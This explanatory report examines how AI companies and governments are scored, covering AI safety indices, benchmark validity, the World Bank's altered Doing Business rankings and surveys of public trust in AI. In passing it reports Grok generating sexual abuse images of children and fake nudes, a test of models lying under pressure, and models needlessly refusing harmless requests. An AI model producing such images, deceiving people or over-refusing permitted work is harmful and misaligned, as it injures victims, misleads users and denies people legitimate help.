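A low grade is therefore stronger evidence of poor safety for some companies than for others. xAI's F for Current Harms rests partly on reports that its Grok model mass-produced sexual abuse images of children and that people used it to make fake nudes of others. Those reports don't depend on what xAI chose to publish. Mistral also did worst or nearly worst on most of the benchmarks, which outsiders can run. But DeepSeek's F for governance mostly reflects a lack of information. Chinese rules require some AI services to undergo security assessments and file details of their algorithms with regulators, so the state may know things about DeepSeek that the reviewers don't. The institute gives its panel a summary of these rules to limit unfairness, and acknowledges that Chinese companies may make few voluntary pledges partly because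 their regulators expect something else of them.

The institute says it designed the indicators around these limits and focused on areas where the evidence shows meaningful differences. For example, it doesn't grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose what they spend on that protection. It also acknowledges that the index covers only part of what matters and may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as safety culture.

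Another argument for grading disclosure is that outsiders can't oversee safety work that is hidden from them. If a company keeps its tests secret, a regulator or customer has no reason to assume that they were good. A low grade fairly indicates that the company has not shown its systems to be safe. It is much weaker evidence that they are more dangerous than a competitor's, although a headline about a company failing on safety suggests that they are.

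### Do the safety benchmarks measure safety?

Benchmark results are less open to selective disclosure, because outsiders can run the tests themselves. The index uses four collections of them, which make up four of the nine indicators for Current Harms:

- HELM Safety, from Stanford, combines five tests of harmful or biased answers.
- AIR-Bench, also from Stanford, measures how often a model appropriately refuses requests in 314 categories of risk.
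- TrustLLM covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness.
- The Center for AI Safety's dashboard has six tests, including whether a model lies under pressure.

A long-standing worry is that such tests reward general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) offers a way to check. The researchers give a set of models many capability tests and score each model on the first principal component, the single combination of those tests on which the models differ most. They then calculate the rank correlation between these capability scores and the models' results on each safety benchmark. If the correlation is high, a developer can improve its safety result just by building a more capable model. The Future of Life Institute cites this research when it says that the tests on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard have a low correlation with capability.

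Newer evidence is less reassuring about some kinds of test. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers say they measure. After dropping eight that barely distinguished between models or had formatting problems, they found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others in their own group. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models tended to do worse.

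Tests of refusal were an exception. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that look suspicious, and testing one ability could not replace testing the other. This finding supports at least part of the index, since AIR-Bench and some of HELM Safety test refusal.

However, one of the five tests in HELM Safety, BBQ, looks doubtful. Its questions are meant to reveal social bias. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might say John, but so might one that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy's correlation with reasoning benchmarks was, on average, 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). They add that BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies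 report when they release a model.

The grading sheets give Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro an accuracy of 0.00 on BBQ and Mistral's model 0.14. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 0.33. Scores this far below chance probably mean that the models gave answers in a form the automatic marking didn't recognise. Google's HELM Safety average of 0.87 leaves out the zero and uses only its other four results. With the zero, it would be 0.70. Mistral's average of 0.67 includes its 0.14, and would be 0.81 without it. If both scores are errors of the same kind, the sheets favour Google by leaving out only its score.

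Averaging also hides differences between models. DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models have almost the same HELM Safety average, 0.80 and 0.81. DeepSeek's model scored only 0.49 on BBQ but 0.90 on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals as well as harmful answers. Z.ai's model got full marks on BBQ but only 0.46 on XSTest.

Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, need different tests. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four of these, none of which appears in the index under its own name. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A model that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, it scores

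F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the cases are unsafe, so a model that labeled every case unsafe would get an F1 score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe to some degree.

How closely R-Judge tracks capability depends on the score used. Across 20 models, the correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.76 for F1 but only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model correctly recognised as safe. The second correlation was 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models. R-Judge and a test of harmful compliance also seemed strongly negatively correlated (−0.64) across seven models, but the correlation vanished across 18. The Future of Life Institute has benchmark results for only eight companies, so any pattern among them, including one between safety and capability, could easily be due to chance.

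Benchmarks probably have limited influence on the final grades. xAI and Google DeepMind have the same averages on HELM Safety, AIR-Bench and TrustLLM, and xAI does better on the fourth collection. But Google DeepMind got a C for Current Harms and xAI an F, because the reviewers also considered what had happened to real people. The sheets had no results from any of the four collections for Meta's model, and Meta got a D-. The institute says that benchmark performance is a minimum standard and leaves out many harms, such as self-harm after conversations with a chatbot. A deeper problem is that the same result can look good or bad depending on who uses the model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that the knowledge that makes a model a good chemistry tutor can also help someone cause harm.

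### Three other ratings

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, grades only companies' safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied its method to 12 frameworks. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which were based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave the highest scores to firm, specific commitments, so "we will" earned more than "we may consider".

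Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, with 24%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would reach 51%, so even the leaders could improve a good deal by adopting what others already do. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Some of these scores are out of date, because Anthropic replaced its assessed policy in February 2026 and SaferAI updated its ratings that July.

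Stelling and colleagues publish a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can see exactly where they disagree. But they take every document at face value and check whether it describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company can score well for having a danger threshold that is far too high. The scores also don't reflect whether a company follows its own framework. xAI ignored its framework when it released Grok 4 without the test results it had promised to share. Stelling and colleagues' defence, similar to the one for the AI Safety Index, is that they chose practices they think companies ought to document publicly, so leaving them out is itself a failing.

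Stanford's index is designed to measure only disclosure. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked whether 13 companies disclose 100 things about their models, from the sources of the training data to water use and whistleblower protection. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but the researchers rewrote the indicators between the two editions, so part of the fall may come from harder questions. Some of it does reflect reduced disclosure. The Israeli company AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

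Companies that wrote their own transparency reports for the Stanford team scored considerably higher than those that left the team to search for the information. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend heavily on a company's effort. This is a smaller problem for their index than for the AI Safety Index, because a company that works to disclose more is more transparent.

The third rating, AI Lab Watch, is a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who last updated it in September 2025. It covers what companies do to prevent catastrophic risks, including safety research and written policies.

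Five companies appear in most of these ratings, which allows a rough comparison:

| Rating | What it covers | Order of the five companies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Policies, tests, harms, governance, disclosure | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |
| SaferAI | Safety frameworks only | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure only | Anthropic and Google ahead of OpenAI, then Meta, then xAI |
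| AI Lab Watch | Work to prevent catastrophic risks | Google DeepMind (20%) well ahead of Meta (5%) |

### Why the ratings differ and what their agreement is worth

Investors have the same trouble with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared ratings from six ESG agencies and found an average correlation of only 0.54. They traced the disagreement to differences in scope (which topics a rater includes), measurement (how it scores a given topic) and weights (how much each topic counts).

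Suppose two raters assess an AI company with a thin safety framework and excellent research. The first considers only the framework and gives it 20 out of 100. The second gives the framework 30 and the research 80, and averages them to get 55. Of the 35-point gap, 10 points come from measurement (30 − 20) and 25 from scope (55 − 30). If the second rater counted the framework three times as much as the research, the change in weights alone would lower the company's score from 55 to 42.5.

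For the ESG agencies, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for only 6%. This fits Gisselquist's view that people worry too much about weights. Even if the agencies had agreed on what to cover, they would still have disagreed a lot. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found signs of a halo effect, since an agency that liked a company overall tended to score it higher on individual topics. The same could happen with the AI Safety Index, because its reviewers know which company they are grading and some grade it in several domains.

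Differences in scope explain much of why the AI ratings disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI scores Meta one point higher because Meta's framework describes threats and monitoring in more detail, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index also give credit for research and testing, where Google DeepMind is stronger. Scope can't explain the whole difference, because the AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's own indicators in its Safety Frameworks domain, and its reviewers still gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The rest could come from measurement, weights or newer versions of the two frameworks. The reviewers choose their own weights and don't publish them, so nobody can calculate how much each factor contributes in the way Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon did.

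Agreement between the ratings is limited confirmation, because they share some of their evidence. The Future of Life Institute pointed out in its newsletter that SaferAI's ratings, like its own, had Anthropic first and OpenAI second. But SaferAI supplied both the indicators and the evidence on safety frameworks for the institute's 2026 index, and only the scoring was separate. The index's Existential Safety domain also builds on AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research. If SaferAI had overlooked a passage in a framework, or AI Lab Watch a research paper, the index's panel could easily have missed it too.

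The Stanford index is more independent, since it uses its own indicators and its researchers gather their own evidence, though they too rely on what companies say. It puts xAI and Mistral in its lowest group, and both also fail the AI Safety Index. This confirms that the two companies disclose very little. DeepSeek also gets an F in the AI Safety Index, but the Stanford index places it in the same middle group as Anthropic and OpenAI, so general secrecy doesn't explain its grade. DeepSeek publishes a fair amount about its models but very little about how it keeps them safe.

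## How governments and companies respond to being scored

DeepSeek could raise its safety grade in several ways, and only some of them would make its models safer. It could run new safety tests, which would be a real improvement. It could publish the results of any tests it already runs, which would document its existing practice better and inform outsiders but leave the models no safer. It could also make a cosmetic change, such as publishing a policy that its engineers never read, or put pressure on the people who assign the grades.

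A score would rise whether a government or company improved its practices, documented existing ones, or successfully complained to the scorer, and the boundaries between these responses are blurred. A company that has to write down its emergency procedure may discover that nobody is responsible for it, so documentation can lead to improvement. Complaining to the scorer is legitimate if the score is wrong.

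### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. It takes its name from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. A simple model shows how it works. Write a country's score as

S = q + e

where q is the real quality of its oversight and e is everything else that raises the score, such as paperwork and lobbying. If q and e are unrelated, the correlation between the score and real quality is

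r = √(variance of q ÷ (variance of q + variance of e))

In a simple model, a country's score is the sum of q, the quality of its AI oversight, and e, the points it gains by working on the score without improving oversight. The two are uncorrelated. While governments care little about the score, e differs little between countries. With a variance of 1 for q and 0.25 for e, the correlation between the score and q is 0.89. Then ministers adopt the score as a target, and some governments put far more effort into e than others. If the variance of e rises to 2, the correlation falls to 0.58, although the indicators haven't changed.

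Paperwork makes the ranking less accurate because governments put unequal effort into it, and the ranking is even less accurate if those with the weakest oversight put in the most. If every government gained the same number of points from paperwork, the scores would be too high but the ranking would be as accurate as before.

AI indices are too new to show this whole process, but the World Bank's *Doing Business* report ran long enough to provoke all four responses.

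### What Doing Business scored

Doing Business appeared annually from 2003 and ranked countries from 2005. By 2019 it covered 190 countries with 41 indicators in ten topics, according to an internal World Bank audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020). The indicators measured, for example, how many days it took to register a company or get a construction permit. Countries mostly scored better for lighter rules and faster procedures.

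Local experts, many of them lawyers, answered the questions by estimating what a hypothetical firm would face if it obeyed every rule. For the tax questions, the firm made ceramic flower pots and had 60 employees. Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues (2021) explain in *Doing Business*, their review for the Bank, that using the same firm everywhere made countries comparable. It also meant that the scores described the rules, not what happened to real firms.

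The World Bank's Enterprise Surveys ask managers of real firms how long it took to get licences and permits. *How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2010) compared their answers with the Doing Business figures in over 100 countries. Doing Business gave 65 days for starting a business in Ecuador. Among 265 Ecuadorian firms that had obtained an operating licence, the fastest tenth needed a day or less and the slowest tenth 60 days or more. For construction permits, the median official time across countries was 210 days, while firms reported an average of 59.

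Stricter rules also affected firms unequally. In countries where the official time for a construction permit was 601 days rather than 77, the predicted time was only 2.7 days longer for a relatively favoured firm (at the 25th percentile), but 130 days longer for a disfavoured firm (at the 90th). In a later paper, *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015) conclude that strict rules, when weakly enforced, mainly create room for "deals" between firms and officials.

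The official number of days and the time firms report can differ without either being wrong, since a firm that skips half the procedures will finish sooner than one that completes them all. Changes over time cast more doubt on the official figures. In countries with more than one Enterprise Survey, when the official number of days fell, the time firms reported was as likely to rise as to fall. Governments were earning better scores for reforms that firms often didn't notice.

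Governments had strong reasons to seek those scores. The Bank cited Doing Business in 681 projects with $15.5 billion in lending, according to Alfaro and colleagues. They report that some governments pursued constructive reforms, while others changed minor technicalities that could improve their rank with little effort. The Bank claimed that more than 70 countries set up committees to work on reforms related to the indicators, according to the political economist André Broome.

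### How staff altered the ranks

Some of the pressure fell on the people who produce the scores. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), lawyers at WilmerHale, reported to the World Bank's board on what happened in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*. They interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

In 2017 the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital. Chinese officials had complained repeatedly that China's rank of 78th did not reflect their reforms, and the draft of the 2018 edition put China at 85th. China's score had improved, but those of countries ranked near it had improved more.

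Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked for a simulation that added Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have put China 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. Staff then considered using the better result of Beijing and Shanghai instead of a weighted average, but that would have raised other countries' scores too. A small group then looked for data points that were open to "reasonable question" and changed three of them. One concerned a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about its effect, and no other country had a law like it, so raising China's score would not affect any other country's. The three changes added nearly a point to China's score and returned the country to 78th place.

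The South China Morning Post's *World Bank review finds ‘pattern of government interference’* reports that Georgieva strongly denied the findings. The board of the International Monetary Fund, which she had gone on to lead, later cleared her of playing an improper role. Machen and colleagues found no proof that Kim had ordered illegitimate changes, and they do not accuse Chinese officials of impropriety.

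In the draft of the 2020 edition, Jordan was the most improved country and Saudi Arabia came second. The investigators found that Simeon Djankov, one of the report's founders, told staff to remove Jordan from first place. Staff checked Jordan's reforms, found them genuine, and raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Saudi Arabia was a major customer for the Bank's paid advice, some of it about Doing Business. Djankov said the idea came from two officials in the Bank's regional department, who denied it. Staff also lowered Azerbaijan's score on Djankov's instructions, by withholding credit for reforms they had largely confirmed. Djankov suspected the Azerbaijani government of influencing the people who supplied the data, and defended the decision as correct.

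BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* and Udayavani's *WB comes out with corrected Doing Business rankings* give the corrected ranks.

| Country | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34 | 28 |

The correction barely changed Saudi Arabia's rank, but it took away the country's title as most improved. The United Arab Emirates' data had changed only because its tax system resembled Saudi Arabia's.

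One intervention changed the scoring method without falsifying any data. Staff had proposed a new way of scoring the protection of minority investors for a later edition, after consultation. Djankov brought the change forward after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The Bank's management later called the new method technically sound, and staff applied it to every country. A scorer can therefore influence the rankings by choosing when to adopt a reasonable change, which is a risk for AI indices that revise their methods with every edition.

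Staff exposed the irregularities by reporting them in June 2020, after Djankov had left. The auditors interviewed 15 team members. Nine said they had felt pressure to manipulate data, and eight of those, the same eight who had made the report, said they had done it. The auditors then examined 112 changes that the team had made to three editions after circulating the drafts inside the Bank. The only nine changes without a properly documented reason were the nine that staff had reported. Five of these had passed the team's usual three-layer review. Recalculating the ranks under other methods, as GIRAI's auditors do, would not have exposed the changes either.

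Governments also pressure the experts. Bank staff told Alfaro and colleagues that they believed officials in several countries had instructed contributors how to answer, although nobody has documented these cases publicly. In 14% of cases, a country had only one or two contributors on a topic, so one intimidated contributor could have decided the result.

### The end of the report and its successor

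The Bank suspended Doing Business in August 2020. It announced that it was ending the report on 16 September 2021, the day it released the law firm's findings, and said that trust in its research was "vital" (World Bank, 2021).

Alfaro and colleagues had just advised the Bank to keep the data but overhaul the project. They wanted it to survey representative samples of firms about their experience, count useful things governments provide, such as infrastructure, and stop selling advice on how to score well. They also wanted it to drop the overall ranking, because aggregating the indicators invited outside interference. An earlier panel had also recommended dropping the ranking in 2013, but the Bank's management refused, arguing that the ranking attracted interest and opened conversations about policy.

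The successor to Doing Business, Business Ready (B-READY), was first published in October 2024. It scores regulations, public services and how efficiently the two work in practice, using surveys of both firms and experts. It has no overall country ranking. Forum New Economy's *Rethinking the World Bank's Doing Business Index* (2022) reports that the World Bank promised a more balanced treatment of public and private actors in an early draft.

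These changes address the main faults but have drawbacks. Broome points out that Doing Business was influential because of its simple ranking and the stigma of placing low in it, so a successor without a ranking may have less effect. Broome also expects fuller disclosure of the method to help consultants who sell governments advice on raising their scores. An index that passes Gisselquist's test of whether outsiders can repeat the calculation would therefore be easier to game. Secrecy is still the worse choice, because it would mostly hide the method from people without contacts inside the Bank.

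### AI ranks as publicity and as targets

Governments now publicise their AI ranks much as they did their Doing Business ranks. At least four, those of Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Egypt and Cambodia, announced large rises in Oxford Insights' 2025 Government AI Readiness Index (Digital State UA, *Ukraine Rises 14 Places in the Global AI Ranking*; The Diplomatic Insight, *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia’s Leader in AI Readiness*; Cairo Governorate, *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025*, 2026; Chea, *Cambodia Moves Up Government AI Readiness Index*, 2026).

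| Country | 2024 rank | 2025 rank | What the government credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 54 | 40 | Digital reform and AI in public services |
| Kazakhstan | 76 | 60 | Stronger institutions, digital infrastructure, AI in public services |
| Egypt | 65 | 51 | Efforts to use AI for the benefit of society |
| Cambodia | 145 | 118 | Infrastructure, skills, policies and legal documents |

Oxford changed its method between the two editions, so an unknown part of each rise may come from the new method rather than from changes in the country. Governments consider the rank worth advertising, but their announcements don't show that the index caused any of the policies. Governments whose ranks fell had little reason to publicize the result.

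Egypt scored 57.5 overall but a perfect 100 for policy capacity, which is supposed to cover implementing policies as well as designing them. Better implementation therefore can't raise that part of its score. Cambodia's announcement comes closest to treating the index as a guide to action. Its ministry expects a better rank once the country has launched a national data centre and a Khmer language model, which may be well worth building but are not forms of oversight.

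Ukraine aims to be among the top three countries in AI implementation by 2030. The government has not said in its announcement which index it will use to judge this, so it is free to pick a favourable one later. The choice matters a lot because the United States can rank first in one index and 27th in another.

Rank targets for Doing Business were more specific. In 2006 King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia called for a place in the top ten by 2010 (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, *The Power of Ranking*, 2019). According to Broome, the American aid agency USAID paid a consultancy to run projects in Kosovo with a top-40 place as a core objective. Kosovo reached the top 40 in the 2018 edition.

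A rank target gives officials a reason to make whatever changes raise the rank with the least effort. China gained seven places from less than one point, and officials in any country whose score is close to its neighbors' in a ranking have the same reason to look for small technical changes. An official with a target in GIRAI would do better to draft laws than to improve courts, because laws earn most of a topic's points even without enforcement, while better courts take years. Whether a country meets its target also depends on what other countries do. China's score improved in 2017, but an accurate ranking would still have placed it 85th, short of any higher target.

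In *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group recognised the motivating power of rankings but advised the Bank to avoid using global indicators as explicit goals for reform. It did not object to agreed targets based on primary data. For AI, a government could promise that independent inspectors will examine a set number of high-risk systems by a set date. Meeting that target would require actual inspections, though they could be superficial.

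### Have scorecards changed AI companies?

The clearest change following a company scorecard is that more companies answer its questions. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that there was at first little or no interest in the survey for the institute's AI Safety Index. In December 2025 the institute reported that five leading companies had taken part for the first time (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

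The scorecard plausibly caused this. Answering counts toward the grade, and the institute publishes the names of companies that don't answer. But California had recently passed SB 53, and companies that would soon have to disclose information by law had less to lose from answering. Participation also stopped growing. Five of eight companies answered in December, and five of nine answered in the next edition.

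The survey mostly elicits better documentation, as with the reports that companies write for Stanford's transparency index. A company that describes its existing whistleblowing policy lets outsiders examine the policy but doesn't change it. Such disclosure can also be temporary, as it was at AI21 Labs.

By contrast, companies have retreated from their safety pledges. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that the institute's reviewers had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. These are the four highest-scoring companies in the index. Scoring did not stop them, but they might have retreated sooner or further without it. Competition is a more likely cause than the scorecard, given that Anthropic's new promise depends on what its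 rivals do.

Tegmark says the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". Companies may well be discussing it, but Tegmark heads the organisation that runs it, and outsiders can't check his claim. Mistral, which failed the 2026 index, disputed its method. The company told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly, because customers add their own safety controls. This is the most useful kind of criticism of a scorer, since readers can judge the argument for themselves. Chinese officials, by contrast, complained about Doing Business in private meetings.

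A better test of whether a scorecard changes companies' behavior would compare the practices it counts with similar ones it doesn't. The institute could gather evidence on 40 practices, announce 20 of them as indicators and keep the rest confidential for a year. If companies improved equally on both halves, the likely cause would be something broader, such as a new law. If only the announced half improved, the scorecard probably had an effect, though perhaps a narrow one. With nine companies the result would be rough, but more informative than the dates of press releases.

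### The case for scoring

The evidence that scores influence governments is better. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons found that, on average across the world, publication of the Doing Business rankings was correlated with faster reform. The countries might have been reforming anyway, so they also ran an experiment that varied the information they gave to professional investors. Seeing the ranking changed how the investors assessed opportunities in a country, which gives governments a practical reason to care. In India, they found politicians who believed that the rank affected investment and their own reputations, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi used similar comparisons to press officials around the country to reform. A World Bank staff paper had predicted in 2005 that keeping score would make everyone want to win.

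Scores can change what governments do even when no money is attached. Kelley and Simmons (2015) found in *Politics by number* that countries were more likely to make human trafficking a crime once the annual American report on trafficking covered them, and also if the report put them on a "watch list".

Police and prosecutors can use a new criminal law, so it is more than a cosmetic change. Still, both studies mainly show governments changing rules, which is also what most AI indices count. They don't show that fewer people were trafficked or that it became easier for firms to operate, and the Enterprise Surveys suggest that it often didn't. Alfaro and colleagues cite a review of a decade of reforms that made it easier for very small businesses to register. Most of the reforms increased the number of registered firms only modestly, if at all.

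Election monitoring may be a better model for AI oversight. Brookings' *Scorecard diplomacy* draws on Kelley's research to claim that observing elections and reporting on them improves their quality. Monitors read the electoral law but also watch the voting and the count, so a government can't satisfy them with legislation alone.

An AI index will probably lead governments to pass more laws, and a scorecard will probably lead companies to produce more documents. This has some value where there were none before. It also makes the number of laws and documents less informative as more governments and companies pay attention to their scores.

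### Which indicators are hardest to game

How easily someone can game an indicator depends mostly on who controls the evidence.

| Evidence | Cheapest way to raise the score | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a law or policy exists | Publish one | Score its application separately |
| A company's answers about itself | Write better answers | Check them against internal records |
| Judgements by a few experts | Influence the experts or the scorer | More experts, chosen at random and anonymous |
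| Experiences of many firms or staff | Pressure many people at once | Large anonymous samples |
| Findings of outside inspectors | Prepare for the inspection | Unannounced visits and published findings |

The items at the top are the easiest to game, but indices rely on them partly because they are the cheapest to collect. Those at the bottom are harder, though not impossible, to game. Counts of reported incidents don't fit in this order, since a company can improve its count by reporting less. Scorers who use these counts should give companies separate credit for detecting and reporting incidents and for having few of them.

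Protecting the scorer matters as much as choosing the indicator. Alfaro and colleagues recommend compulsory anonymity for contributors, publication of the raw answers and code, and an outside board that recalculates the results before publication. They also recommend strictly separating the people who score countries from those who advise them for money. Among AI ratings, SaferAI had a mild form of this conflict when it graded a framework it had helped to write. Readers can check SaferAI's published reasons, whereas nobody outside the World Bank could check the reasons for China's three altered data points.

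## What surveys of trust in AI and its regulators measure

Large public surveys are harder to manipulate than the judgements of a few experts, but they are easy to misread. A headline about "trust in AI" can refer to trust in what AI systems produce, in the companies that build them, in the government as a regulator of AI, or in the government as a user of AI. Support for more regulation is separate from all of these, because people can want more rules whether or not they trust the government to write them.

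### Five questions with different answers

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a University of Melbourne and KPMG study. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes the Ipsos results and those of a Pew survey of 25 countries from the same spring. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) covers its member countries, where the organisation added questions about AI to its 2025 survey of trust in public institutions. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults with separate questions about governments, companies and AI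 systems.

| Subject | Question | Possible answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems (Gillespie and colleagues) | "How willing are you to trust AI?" | Seven, from completely unwilling to completely willing | 46% willing, 19% neither, 35% unwilling |
| AI companies (Bullock and colleagues) | To what extent do you trust companies, as one part of AI systems? | 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much) | Average of 3.4 |
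| Government as regulator (Ipsos) | Do you trust your government to regulate AI responsibly? | Share who agree | 54% on average |
| Government as regulator (OECD) | How likely is the government to regulate new technologies, such as AI, appropriately? | 0 to 10, where 6 or more is "likely" | 42% likely |
| Government as user (OECD) | How confident are you that humans will keep the final say in critical areas? | 0 to 10, where 6 or more is "confident" | 37% confident, 36% not |
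| More regulation (Gillespie and colleagues) | "Regulation of AI is needed" | Strongly disagree to strongly agree | 70% agree |

A country can score high on one of these questions and low on another. Only about a quarter of Finns are willing to trust AI systems, the lowest share among the 47 countries Gillespie and colleagues surveyed, and no more than a third think existing AI rules are adequate. Yet 56% of Finns told the OECD that their government would probably regulate new technologies appropriately, well above the average of 42%. These answers are compatible because someone can distrust AI systems, think the existing rules are inadequate and still expect the government to improve them.

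Trust in AI systems also varies with what the system is used for and which quality people are asked about. Worldwide, 52% of people are willing to trust AI in healthcare but only 42% in human resources. About 65% believe that AI systems can give accurate and helpful results, while 52% believe they are safe and ethically sound.

In the Ipsos survey, trust in regulators was lowest in the United States, at 31%, and highest in Singapore, at 81%. But when Pew asked Americans that spring whether they trusted their government to regulate AI "effectively", 44% said they did and 47% didn't. The wording may explain part of the 13-point gap between the US figures, since a person could think a government responsible but incompetent, or the reverse. The two surveys also used different samples. Stanford HAI gives only the share who agreed with Ipsos's statement, so the other 69% of Americans surveyed may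 include many with no opinion.

Americans' low trust in their government does not mean they oppose regulation. In a 2025 survey of all 50 states, also in Stanford HAI's report, 41% said federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% said it would go too far, and about a third were unsure.

Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted governments more were somewhat less likely to support slowing down AI development (a correlation of −0.28). This seems to be because people who trust governments also tend to trust AI companies, and people who trust AI companies see less need for restrictions. When the researchers used a broader measure of trust in government and compared people with similar trust in companies and in AI, the relationship was positive. One standard deviation more trust in government went with 0.23 standard deviations more support for a slowdown. A survey that measured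 only trust in government could therefore have misled readers about how that trust relates to support for regulation.

Measured support for regulation also depends on how the question is asked. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 70% of people agreed that regulation is needed, but the question didn't require them to give anything up. When Ipsos and Google asked people to choose between advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation and protecting industries through regulation, 41% chose regulation.

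Many newer polls ask about people's mood. Lahiri, in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*, reports that 52% of Americans now tell Pew they are more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% are more excited than concerned. But concern could rise because AI has become more powerful, even if oversight has stayed the same or improved. Lahiri also cites a survey for the European Commission in which 84% of Europeans agreed that AI and robots need careful management. Few people are likely to disagree with that, so the figure doesn't help much in choosing between policies. A CNBC poll was more specific, asking 1,088 people whether they trusted nine leaders of the AI industry to act responsibly. Majorities distrusted each of the nine, from 65% for Microsoft's Satya Nadella to 81% for Palantir's Alex Karp.

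### What people expect of government AI

The OECD asked respondents how confident they were that government agencies using AI in the future would achieve six outcomes. More people were confident about better-tailored services (43%) and lower costs (42%) than about fair treatment (35%), openness about where agencies use AI (34%) or the protection of personal data (32%). They were almost evenly split on human control of critical decisions, with 37% confident and 36% not. About a third (35%) weren't confident about any of the six outcomes, while 22% were confident about five or six.

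People seem to trust public agencies less with their data when AI is involved. When the OECD asked whether a public agency would use people's data only for legitimate purposes, without mentioning AI, 52% thought it likely. That is 20 points more than the share who expect agencies to protect personal data when they use AI. AI probably doesn't account for the whole gap, because the questions also differ in other ways. For example, an agency that uses data only for legitimate purposes can still fail to protect it from hackers.

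The question on human control comes closest to AI oversight as usually understood, but respondents had to answer it with a prediction. An official might approve every recommendation an AI system makes without reading it, and few members of the public would be able to notice. Respondents may also have had quite different systems in mind. Just before the questions, the OECD gave them a short explanation of AI with Siri, Alexa and online recommendations as examples, and someone thinking of Siri may not worry much about who has the final say.

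### Who answers, and how

Online surveys miss people who are rarely online. Gillespie and colleagues matched their samples to each country's population by age, sex and region where they could, but 87% of their Indian respondents had a university degree, and only 32% of those in the United Arab Emirates were women. In China, people over 65 made up 10% of the sample instead of the expected 17%. This matters because younger and university-educated people trust AI more. Trust was higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones (57% against 39%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education. But the adjustment can't correct for any difference in trust between people who never join online panels and panel members of the same age and education.

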